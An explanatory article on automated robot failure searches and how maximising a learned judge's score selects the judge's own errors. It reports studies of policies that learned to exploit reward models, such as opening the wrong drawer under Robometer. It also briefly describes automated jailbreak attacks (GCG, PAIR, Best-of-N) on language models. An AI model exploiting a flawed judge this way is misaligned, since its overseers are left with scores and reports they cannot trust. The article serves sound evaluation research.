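# Robot failure searches that exploit errors in their own failure judge

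## How a failure search works and how its findings can be false

A robot policy is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that learn from recordings of robots at work. Developers usually test a policy on a benchmark, a fixed set of simulated tasks, and report the share of attempts that succeed. This average doesn't show where the policy fails, and random testing can miss failures that are rare or clustered in a small range of conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, and that fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

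A scenario search instead looks for failures automatically. It proposes scenarios (settings of conditions such as lighting, object positions or friction), runs the policy in each and keeps the ones where the policy appears to fail. Uesato and colleagues' search needed a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of failing test scenes for the vision-language-action model GR00T-N1.6 from 35.6% under random testing to 65.3%.

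A failure oracle determines whether a run counts as a failure. It may be a rule computed from the simulator's state, a learned model or a person. A learned oracle, or judge, is usually a vision-language model given images or video of the run. Judges make mistakes, so a search that keeps whatever the judge marks as a failure will also keep scenes in which the robot succeeded but the judge wrongly marked the run as a failure.

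### The search loop

Suppose a simulated arm is instructed to "put the cube in the tray", and a tester wants to know when it fails. The search may change the brightness and angle of a lamp, the position of an obstacle on the table, and the mass and friction of the cube. Each combination of these values is one scenario. The example is invented, but its conditions are typical. Kim varied friction, mass and the number of obstacles in simulated pick-and-place, and randomised the lighting between 200 and 2,000 lux (*ROBOGATE*, 2026).

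Each round of the search starts with a batch of proposed scenarios, which are at first drawn at random from the permitted ranges. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) tested an arm that moves cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. Each scenario was a list of ten numbers: two coordinates and a rotation for each of three boxes, plus the light level. The simulator then builds the scene and runs the policy in it until the policy finishes or time runs out. Simulation is the slow part. One scenario took around 280 seconds, so a budget of 220 scenarios took about 17 hours.

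Each finished run gets a failure score, the number that the search maximises. A plain pass or fail gives the search little to climb, since two successes look alike even if one of them nearly went wrong. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore scored a scenario by how far the vision model's estimates of box position and angle were from the truth. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, compared the policy's actions in the altered scene with its actions in the unaltered one. A policy can do the same task in several ways, though, so a changed movement does not prove a failure, and they added a large bonus for runs in which the task failed:

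$$L = -\sum_{i} \cos(A^{i}_{\text{clean}}, A^{i}_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda \cdot I_{\text{fail}}$$

Here the cosine measures how similar the two action vectors are at step *i*, *I*<sub>fail</sub> is 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise, and λ is a large positive constant. The cube example uses a simpler score, which is the judge's estimate of the probability that the arm failed to put the cube in the tray.

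The search then uses the scores to choose what to try next. Humeniuk and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which splices together the number lists of high-scoring scenarios and alters some entries at random. Liu and colleagues drew scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each round, shifted and reshaped it towards the best scorers. Kanwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the runs so far. One version of their method picks the scene with the highest weighted sum of predicted failure probability and distance from the scenes already tried, giving more weight to predicted failure as the search goes on. When the budget runs out, the search reports the top-scoring scenarios as its findings.

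A failure search tries to raise a score, so it finds failures only as well as the score tracks them. On an arm with a suction gripper, Humeniuk and colleagues' genetic algorithm found 794 failures, while random sampling found 532. But the algorithm found only 12 cases in which the arm failed even though the vision model was accurate, while random sampling found 22. They attribute this to the score, which rewarded vision errors.

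Uesato and colleagues had already described the general problem. Their search used a learned predictor *f* of the true failure probability *f*\*, and they pointed out that *f*\* may not be large in the scenario where *f* is largest. As a precaution, they drew a fresh random batch of scenarios each time and ran only the one with the highest *f*. However, they used the predictor only to choose scenarios before the run. The simulator then showed whether the humanoid's head had dropped below a fixed height, so a bad prediction wasted one episode. A judge evaluates the run afterward, so its mistakes end up in the list of findings unless someone checks them.

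### Verdict and outcome

In a simulator, the tester can sometimes replace the judge with a state predicate, which is a rule computed from simulator state. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing benchmarks use these rules. If the instruction is to put a bowl in a drawer and shut it, for example, the rule tests whether the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is closed. These rules take expertise to write and often fit a single task, and a physical robot has no simulator state to compute them from. A judge is appealing because one model can score many tasks from video.

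To tell whether a judge is wrong, the tester needs a reference outcome. This is the best available answer to whether the robot failed, and it must be independent of the judge. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) has a set-up close to the cube example. A simulated two-armed robot transferred a cube whose friction and starting position varied. The reference outcome came from the cube's true pose, which the failure detector never received.

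| | Reference outcome: the robot failed | Reference outcome: the robot succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle's verdict: failure** | Confirmed failure (the cube is on the floor, and the judge reports a failure) | False alarm (the cube is in the tray, and the judge reports a failure) |
| **Oracle's verdict: success** | Missed failure (the cube is on the floor, and the judge reports a success) | Confirmed success (the cube is in the tray, and the judge reports a success) |

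A scenario that the search kept because it triggers a false alarm is an oracle-exploiting finding.

Papers define a "positive" differently, so their published error rates have to be converted before they fit this table. In *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a benchmark for two-armed robots, a positive is a detected failure. Its vision-language observer had a high false positive rate on 101 failed and 29 successful runs, and these errors are false alarms. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a reward model, a judge whose score serves as a training signal, and defines a positive as a detected success. It reports 45 false positives and 6 true positives for a competing model, RoboReward, and these false positives are missed failures.

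### Training and searching reward opposite mistakes

The quantity being maximised determines which of the judge's two mistakes causes harm. Training a policy against a judge maximises the success score, so it favours runs that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own completion signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training with Robometer reinforced opening the wrong drawer because this scored far above the other failures, which made almost no progress and accounted for most of the initial policy's attempts.

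A failure search looks for scenarios that get a high failure score from its judge. If the judge accepts the wrong drawer as a success, the scenario scores low and the search moves elsewhere, so it misses a real failure but doesn't report a false one. The search favours successful runs that the judge mistakes for failures, and these produce false findings. For example, a scenario in which the cube is in the tray but hidden behind an obstacle can score as high as one in which the arm drops the cube.

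A judge's bias therefore does different harm in training and in a search. *FailBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models as judges of robot runs, informally inspected a small share of the models' errors, and in those cases the models resolved ambiguity in favour of success. A judge with that bias makes a poor training reward, while in a search it mostly causes real failures to be missed. The over-critical observer in *RoboTwin 2.0* would fill a search's findings with false alarms. A lenient judge can still produce false findings, because a search keeps changing the lamp and the obstacle until the judge reports a failure, and keeping only the top-scoring cases concentrates any false alarms.

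### Four sources of spurious findings

A spurious finding is a reported failure that does not show a fault in the policy. A misreading by the judge is one of four possible causes.

In one kind of judge error, the arm sets the cube in the tray, but the obstacle blocks the judge's camera and the judge reports that the cube is missing. *FailBench* contains a case with a similar cause, in which a model mistook a failure for a success. From one camera, the gripper appeared to be holding some grapes, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model had received all three views.

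**Simulator artefact.** The arm lowers the cube into the tray and lets go, but the physics engine, the software that computes contact and motion, throws the cube back out. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents this with a can in a basket. In one four-millisecond step, the engine reported a false overlap between the can and the basket wall, and removing the overlap accelerated the can from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an event of this type. These events did not necessarily cause all 40 failures. 19 successful runs also contained one, and when the flagged runs were replayed with a cap on the speed at which the engine separates objects, success on the five tasks rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%.

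A state predicate does not prevent this kind of false finding. The cube really is outside the tray, so the oracle and the reference outcome agree, and the run counts as a confirmed failure even though the policy did nothing wrong.

**The scenario can fall outside the rules.** The search may make the cube too heavy for the arm to lift, or move the obstacle so that it covers the tray, so that no policy could succeed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found an accidental case in LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the widely used LIBERO benchmark. One of its tests replaces a living-room scene with a kitchen, but a bug made the kitchen load the living room's file of object positions, so the objects started in midair, fell and bounced off the table. Automated checks catch some of these problems. All 8,000 altered scenes in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) passed tests of stability, placement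 and visibility, but according to its documentation, these tests do not show that a robot could still complete the task in every scene.

Other scenarios are possible in the simulator but break the assumptions under which the system is supposed to work. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call only these failures "spurious". One of their examples is an autopilot that does not reach its target altitude while the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle almost closed. They add that such inputs still show where a system needs safeguards. It can be hard to distinguish spurious failures from real ones. One of the arms that Humeniuk and colleagues tested could not pick up boxes that lay too close together for its gripper. This is a fault of the whole machine, though not of the vision model, and the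 engineers they interviewed suggested spacing the boxes out on the conveyor.

**The task definition can disagree with the instruction.** The policy is told to put the cube in the tray, but the oracle's rule also requires the cube to lie square to the tray's edges. A slippery cube comes to rest at an angle, so the oracle records a failure. The code implements the rule correctly, but the rule defines a different task from the one the policy was given. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the success rules of three simulated benchmarks and confirmed 61 defects, 21 of which rejected runs that satisfied the instruction. In one case, a policy placed a stapler on a mat as told, but the rule rejected the run because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. On the benchmark RoboDojo, where most of the defects were of this type, repairing the rules raised one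 policy's success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. Chen and colleagues report a similar case, in which a shoe's toe had to point in a direction that the instruction never mentioned.

If the tester computes the reference outcome with the same faulty rule as the judge, the table will show no disagreement even though the judge is still wrong. The reference outcome must instead be based on whether the robot carried out the instruction.

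### Darkness, the hard case

The cube's mass and friction change how it moves, and they affect the judge's images only through the motion of the cube and the arm. Moving a camera that only the judge uses would change the judge's images but not the run. The lamp's effects are harder to reason about because its light reaches both the policy's camera and the judge's.

If the search turns the lamp almost off, the policy may lose sight of the cube and drop it beside the tray, which is a real failure. Or the policy may place the cube correctly, but the judge receives a nearly black picture and reports a failure. In that case the finding is a false alarm caused by the judge's error. Both errors can also happen in one run, when the arm drops the cube and the judge reports a failure without being able to see where it went. That verdict is correct only by luck, since the judge would have reported a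 failure whatever the arm had done.

Lighting alone can make a policy fail. Liu and colleagues ran a version of the policy OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. It failed 15.3% of the time under normal conditions, 28.0% under random lighting and 55.0% under the worst lighting their search found. LIBERO's success rules use the state of the objects, not the images, so the lighting could have changed those verdicts only by changing what the robot did.

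To isolate the judge's share, a tester instead keeps what happened fixed and changes only the picture. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) did this with camera position, showing nine judges 348 end states from stacking and tray tasks, each from four views. For the lamp, a tester can re-render a stored run, drawing new images of it in better light.

Without checking a reference outcome such as the simulator state, a tester can't tell from a scene's appearance whether a reported failure is real. Suppose the search returns 40 nearly dark scenarios, all with top scores, and the simulator state shows the cube in the tray in 16 of them and elsewhere in the other 24. The precision of findings, the share of reported failures that the reference outcome confirms, is then 24 out of 40, or 60%. A tester who trusts the judge would report 16 failures that never happened, while one who discards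 every odd-looking scene would lose 24 real failures, which may be the most important ones if the robot will work in a dim warehouse.

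## Why maximising a failure score selects the judge's errors

Most of the failures a judge reports can be false even before a search begins, because most runs of a good policy succeed. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of scenarios, and the judge flags 80% of those failures but also wrongly flags 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 random runs, the policy fails 20 times, and the judge flags 16 of these failures and 49 of the 980 successes. Only 16 of the 65 flagged runs, or about 25%, are real failures.

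The same calculation works for any policy and judge. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that the judge detects and *f* the share of successes that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The less often a policy fails, the smaller the share of the judge's flags that are real failures. At the 35.6% failure rate in Kanwal and colleagues' random tests, about 90% of this judge's flags would be real. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, and at that rate the judge would raise almost 7,000 false alarms for every fall it detected.

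A search raises *p* because it steers towards scenes where the policy fails, and this alone would make flags more trustworthy. But it can also raise *f*, because it steers towards scenes where the judge makes mistakes.

### Many tries make a rare error likely

Suppose the judge is much better and raises a false alarm on only 1% of successful runs, independently each time. A search tries 200 scenarios, about as many as Humeniuk and colleagues' budget allowed, and the policy succeeds in all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

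$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

On average there will be two false alarms. A tester who reports the top-scoring scenario will therefore probably report a failure for a policy that never failed. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 3,900 to bring the chance of this down to 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take nearly 12,000 successful runs with no false alarms.

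A 1% false-alarm rate can mean two things. The judge might have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure on any run, or it might do so on every run in 1% of the scenarios, such as those where the obstacle hides the tray from its camera. With 200 scenarios drawn at random, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% either way. A search that learns from its scores gets more false alarms in the second case. Once a genetic algorithm has found one such scenario, it generates more like it, and two false alarms can become dozens.

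### A top score is part severity and part error

So far the judge has only said pass or fail. Most searches use a graded score, which can be split into two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true severity} + \text{judge error}$$

Severity is how badly the run really went. Suppose severity and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve) with the same spread. A scenario can then get a high score because it is severe or because the judge overrates its severity. On average, severity and error each account for half of the score's excess over the mean.

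Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. They studied reward models that score a language model's answers, but the algebra is the same. The share of the excess that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{severity})}{\text{Var}(\text{severity}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

which is one half when the variances are equal. If both standard deviations are 1, the top score among 200 scenarios averages about 3.9, of which 1.9 is severity and 1.9 is error (the figures are rounded). The most severe of the 200 scenarios has a severity of about 2.7 on average. So the search still finds a scenario much worse than a typical one, but it is only half as bad as its score suggests.

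Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

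The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler attributed this figure to an error in their simulation and raised it to 0.54.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the result does not depend on normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average. In a failure search, the "best" option is the most severe failure.

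The curse comes from errors that differ between scenes, and it is worst where they vary most. If a judge adds 0.1 to every scene's failure score, the ranking stays the same and the search picks the same scene. But suppose severity has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, while the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in bright scenes and 2 in dark ones. A dark scene is then about 25 times as likely as a bright one to score above 3. Yet at a score of 3, the expected severity is 2.4 in a bright scene and only 0.6 in a dark one. A search that ranks scenes by raw score will therefore return mostly dark scenes, most of them much less severe than their scores.

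### Rare, very large errors

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen, but a real judge may be nearly right most of the time and occasionally very wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when only cases scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is then raised, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, meaning that extreme values are much more common, the average true value of the kept cases falls back to that of all cases, so selecting by score becomes no better than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept cases grows without limit.

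Suppose a judge is right in 99% of scenes but adds 6 to the score in the other 1%. Severity again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of the scenes that score above 4, 99.7% come from the faulty 1%, and their average severity, including the few scored correctly, is about 0.07. The search has mostly selected scenes in which the judge's score is wrong and the robot does about as well as usual.

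It is unclear how well the theorems describe robot judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. The lamp in the cube example breaks that assumption because it affects both the arm and the judge. A judge that reports a probability cannot give a score above 1, so its errors have no infinite tail. For such a judge, the result of maximising the score depends on which scenes score close to 1.

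Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest a further reason why hard selection goes wrong. If bell-curve noise were the only problem, the true value would keep rising with the score, just more slowly. They found that it rose and then fell. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller models on its preferences, and then picked the best of *n* answers according to a small model, with *n* as high as 60,000. The large model's score of the chosen answers followed

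$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original distribution. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any that the small model had seen in training. A scenario search could take a judge into similar territory, with lamp angles and obstacle positions that appear in none of its training videos.

In more recent work on language models, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the true gain from selection grows roughly as the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Once optimisation exceeds that logarithm, more of it adds no true gain. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this ceiling by only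 about 40%.

### How search pressure changes the mix

For policies trained against a judge, Luo and colleagues used a formula called an exponential tilt to predict which outcomes become more common. It also works as a simple model of a scenario search. Sort the scenarios into groups, each with its own failure score. The search multiplies each group's share by exp(score/β) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

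$$\text{new share}_g = \frac{\text{old share}_g \; e^{\,\text{score}_g/\beta}}{\sum_h \text{old share}_h \; e^{\,\text{score}_h/\beta}}$$

A smaller β makes the search favour high scores more strongly. If one group scores higher than another by β, the search multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring group's share to the other's by *e*, about 2.7.

Suppose 2% of scenarios are real failures, which the judge scores at 0.7. Another 3% are false alarms, in which the robot succeeds but the judge gives a score of 0.9, perhaps because the tray is hidden. The remaining 95% are harmless and score 0.1. The last column of the table counts every scenario that scores above 0.5 as a finding.

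| Search pressure | Real failures | False alarms | Harmless scenes | Precision of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sampling) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 95.0% | 40% |
| β = 0.5 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 81.5% | 31% |
| β = 0.2 | 13.4% | 54.8% | 31.8% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 8.2% | 90.8% | 1.0% | 8% |
| β = 0.05 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1% |

Under light pressure, real failures and false alarms both become more common, because a group of scenes grows as long as it scores above the current average. The average starts at only 0.14 because nearly all scenes are harmless, so both groups score well above it and replace some of the harmless scenes.

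Under heavy pressure, false alarms displace real failures as well. Once the average score passes 0.7, real failures score below average and their share starts to shrink. Here that happens at a β of about 0.18, when real failures make up 14% of the scenes. Below a β of about 0.057, the search finds real failures less often than random sampling would.

Precision falls throughout, even while the search is finding more real failures. A tester who sees more confirmed failures could easily conclude, wrongly, that the judge is working well. Luo and colleagues describe the same two regimes in policy training, where the formula's predictions closely matched the measured changes.

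Some failure searches use this formula directly. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) used a form of exponential tilting to estimate how often such systems fail. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, sample scenarios from a tilted distribution to find failures in simulated vehicles and control systems. Their β multiplies the score, so a large β in their paper means a hard search. They proved that tilting changes the original mix of scenarios as little as possible for a given average score. They also proved that tilting makes real failures more common only if the average exponential weight is higher among real failures than among all other scenes. This condition fails in the last row of the table. Like Uesato and colleagues, they check each proposed scenario in the simulator, so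 a bad score only wastes a run.

The tilt idealises real search algorithms, so the percentages in the table are not a forecast for any particular search. It assumes that the search can draw from the whole range of scenarios and only changes how often each group comes up. A genetic algorithm works from a small population and can get stuck around one early high scorer, though Kanwal and colleagues' bonus for distance helps prevent this. A genetic algorithm can also combine settings into scenes that random sampling would almost never produce, and the original shares give little information about those.

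The overall pattern does not depend on the exponential and also appears when a search draws *N* random scenarios and keeps the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives exactly how this selection changes the mix, in a study of why language models trained on human ratings tend to agree with users' false beliefs. With the three groups above, the chance that the search keeps a real failure rises to 19% at *N* = 25 and then falls. At *N* = 200, it keeps a false alarm 99.8% of the time. The search uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if false alarms scored 0.71 instead of 0.9.

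### Random errors average out and systematic ones do not

Some of a judge's errors are random. A vision-language model can give different answers to the same video because it picks its words partly by chance. Other errors are systematic, such as when the judge misreads the same dark video the same way every time.

Judging each video several times reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Only 25% of the flags from the judge described at the start were real failures. If that judge's errors are random and independent, taking the majority of three judgments per video lowers its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises its detection rate from 80% to 90%, so about 72% of its flags are real. If its errors are entirely systematic, the three judgments always agree and the figure stays at 25%.

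The same goes for a search's top result. In the example with 200 scenarios, the top scenario scored 3.9, but its true severity was 1.9. If the error is random, judging it again gives 1.9 on average, which reveals the inflation. If the error is systematic, the second score is also 3.9, and the tester may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

For language-model judges, the shared part of the error can be very large. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the same model vote several times on which of two answers was better, for 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if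 their errors were independent.

Using several judges can still reduce the biases they do not share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the error of an average score into parts, and the part due to judge bias shrinks only when more of the panel's judges are used, not when the same judge scores more outputs. This bias disappears when the whole panel is used, but only because the paper measures each judge's bias against the panel's average. An error that every judge makes, such as mistaking a dark tray for an empty one, would remain.

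Testing more scenarios does not help either. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes this point about comparing two versions of a language-model system. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its errors only shrink the measured difference between them, and a tester can scale it back up. If its accuracy differs between the versions, it adds a bias that testing more tasks will not remove. Similarly, a judge that is less accurate in dark scenes than in bright ones will make darkness look more dangerous than it is, however many dark scenes the search tries.

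### Why a good average does not protect a search

Developers usually choose a judge by its average accuracy, which is a poor guide to how it will behave in a search. The judge with 25% precision labelled 94.7% of all runs correctly, but a judge that labelled every run a success would have been correct on about 98%.

Two judges with the same accuracy can give very different results. The judge in the table scores real failures 0.7 and false alarms 0.9. A second judge could make the same mistakes on the same scenes but score real failures 0.9 and false alarms 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, both classify 97% of scenes correctly. Yet at β = 0.1, only 8% of the search's findings are real with the first judge, compared with 83% with the second.

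A test of how well the judge ranks runs would barely show the difference. With the judge in the table, a randomly chosen real failure outscores a randomly chosen success 97% of the time, because nearly all successes are harmless scenes with low scores. The few successes that outscore the real failures hardly affect the average, but they are the ones the search will find. Robometer has a similar weakness. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, it ranked successes above failures 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

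According to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, average accuracy is a reasonable guide when a judge filters a fixed set of recordings or ranks finished policies, because nobody has chosen the examples to exploit it. When the judge serves as a training reward, one rare region where it scores wrongly can be enough to make it useless. The survey does not discuss failure searches, but the same reasoning applies, since a search also chooses its scenes by their scores. All the accuracy figures in the survey came from examples that nobody had searched for.

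A judge that leans towards calling runs successful on average does little to prevent false flags either. Suppose it misses half of all failures and wrongly flags just 1% of successes. If the policy fails 2% of the time, 1,000 random runs give about 10 real flags and 10 false ones. About half the flags are false because there are 49 successes for every failure.

The search then acts on the remaining differences between scores. If leniency lowers every score by the same amount, it cancels out of the tilt formula and the search prefers the same scenes as before. If it lowers most scores but leaves a few false alarms near the top, a hard enough search will still find them. Shapira and colleagues make the equivalent point about language models, where a few very high-scoring bad answers can decide the outcome under strong optimisation, even when bad answers score lower on average.

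## What has been measured when optimisers meet imperfect judges

No published study appears to have counted how many of the failures reported by a robot failure search are mistakes by its judge. Two lines of work come close. Some researchers have trained robot policies against learned judges and recorded what the policies learned to do, but this training rewards false successes rather than false failures. Others have checked the results of automated attacks on language models. These attacks reward false failures, but their judges assess text rather than video.

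### Robot policies trained against a judge

The most thorough robot experiment is CriticHack. Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which produces each short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. The policy attempted the drawer task in simulation, Robometer scored eight video frames of each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score. One training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

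Luo and colleagues tested all the trained policies on the same 512 random seeds and determined the outcomes from the simulator's joint and contact data, which the judge never received. A success meant that the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A wrong-drawer failure meant that the task failed and the upper drawer, which started partly open, opened more than 20 millimetres further.

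The researchers repeated the training with a second judge, RoboReward-8B, and with a control reward, which was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also ran the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three control policies on a real Franka arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each group got 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
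|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five Robometer runs. The control runs had the same task, starting policy and algorithm, so the difference comes from the reward. After three more runs of each kind, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3 points higher for the Robometer policies than for the control policies. If the reward made no difference, a gap that large would arise in about 2 out of 10,000 random regroupings of the runs. On the robot the gap was 14.2 points, with a wide 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

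The success rate also rose, both in simulation and on the robot, so a team that tracked only that measure would have concluded that training against the judge had worked.

The effect was smaller for a second starting policy, which had already received some training against learned judges. Its wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 points with Robometer and did not clearly change with the simulator's signal. Luo and colleagues compared its runs before and after Robometer training, seed by seed. Of the runs that had failed in some other way before training, usually with little progress, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

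In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore another cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks from one of the two positions higher, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's runs and the exponential tilt to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. That arrangement had a near-red decoy in the favoured position, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. Wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero in both of the other arrangements, one with the two cubes swapped and one that mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one. Luo and colleagues made this prediction before training but made their Robometer predictions for the drawer task afterwards, so stacking is the stronger test.

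The position bias also affects correct runs. Correct stacks scored 0.55 on average when the red cube started in one position and 0.73 when it started in the other. A search that varied the cube's starting position would therefore give some successful runs a higher failure score just because of where the cube started.

Stronger optimisation made the results worse. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. With one of two training algorithms, the selector came to choose the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Over 64 test runs, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 in one repetition and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while Robometer's average score more than doubled. With the simulator's signal instead of Robometer's, the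 same method reached 54 and 58 successes. This matches the tilt model under heavy optimisation pressure, where high-scoring errors displace genuine cases.

The judge was least reliable at the top of its ranking. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 runs from the second starting policy and 40 checkpoints of its training. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of these runs but 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest. The other three (19%) were successes, compared with 30% of all the runs. The ranking was more useful further down, and 100 of the top 256 runs (39%) were successes.

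CriticHack shows that optimisation can concentrate a robot judge's errors, both in simulation and on real hardware. It does not indicate how many false alarms a scenario search would return, because a failure search takes its findings from the opposite end of such a ranking, and a judge that is too generous at one end is not necessarily too harsh at the other.

Errors that fall on particular kinds of run can do more harm than the same number of random ones. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* tests this with a scripted controller that stacked cubes or placed one in a tray. In each round the controller made 100 attempts, and the researchers refitted its settings to the attempts that a judge accepted. In a comparison version, they kept the judge's number of wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes in each round, but chose at random which runs were misjudged.

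The judge's own errors clearly did more harm than random errors in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the other four were inconclusive. The largest effect appeared when Qwen3-VL-8B judged the tray task from a low front camera. With the judge's own errors, the final controller succeeded in 75.8% of attempts and left the cube on the table behind the tray in 15.4%. With random errors, it succeeded in 92.8% and left the cube there in 1.2%. Each comparison used only five repetitions.

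Training on a flawed judge's selections was often still better than no training. In an earlier round of the experiments, the researchers tracked the failures that each judge was prone to accept. Training made these failures rarer in six of seven settings. The exception was again Qwen3-VL-8B with the tray and front camera, where these failures rose by 7.8 points.

### Automated attacks on language models

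An automated attack on a language model has the same aim as a failure search. It tries many prompts to make the model write something harmful, and a judge decides whether it worked. A harmless answer that the judge labels harmful is equivalent to a false alarm in a failure search.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on such attacks with human ratings. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a standard test set and attacked four openly available models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

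- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several answers.
- GCG adds a string of characters, tuned so that the model starts its answer by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE tunes the string with feedback from a judge.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt again and again.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the prompt, up to 10,000 times per request, and keeps the answer that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.

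Best-of-N is the closest to a simple scenario search that draws many random scenarios and keeps the one with the highest failure score.

A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people rated only those it flagged, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless recipe still counted as harmful. The false alarms were therefore not just cases of a model giving instructions that wouldn't work.

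Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers. By that measure, Best-of-N had the highest success rate in the paper's main comparison. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest rate. The reversal comes from a single case, and the size of the correction varied between models and attacks.

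If two scenario searches use the same judge, the one that reports more failures may be better at finding faults in the policy or better at triggering false alarms. The judge's counts alone are not enough to tell which.

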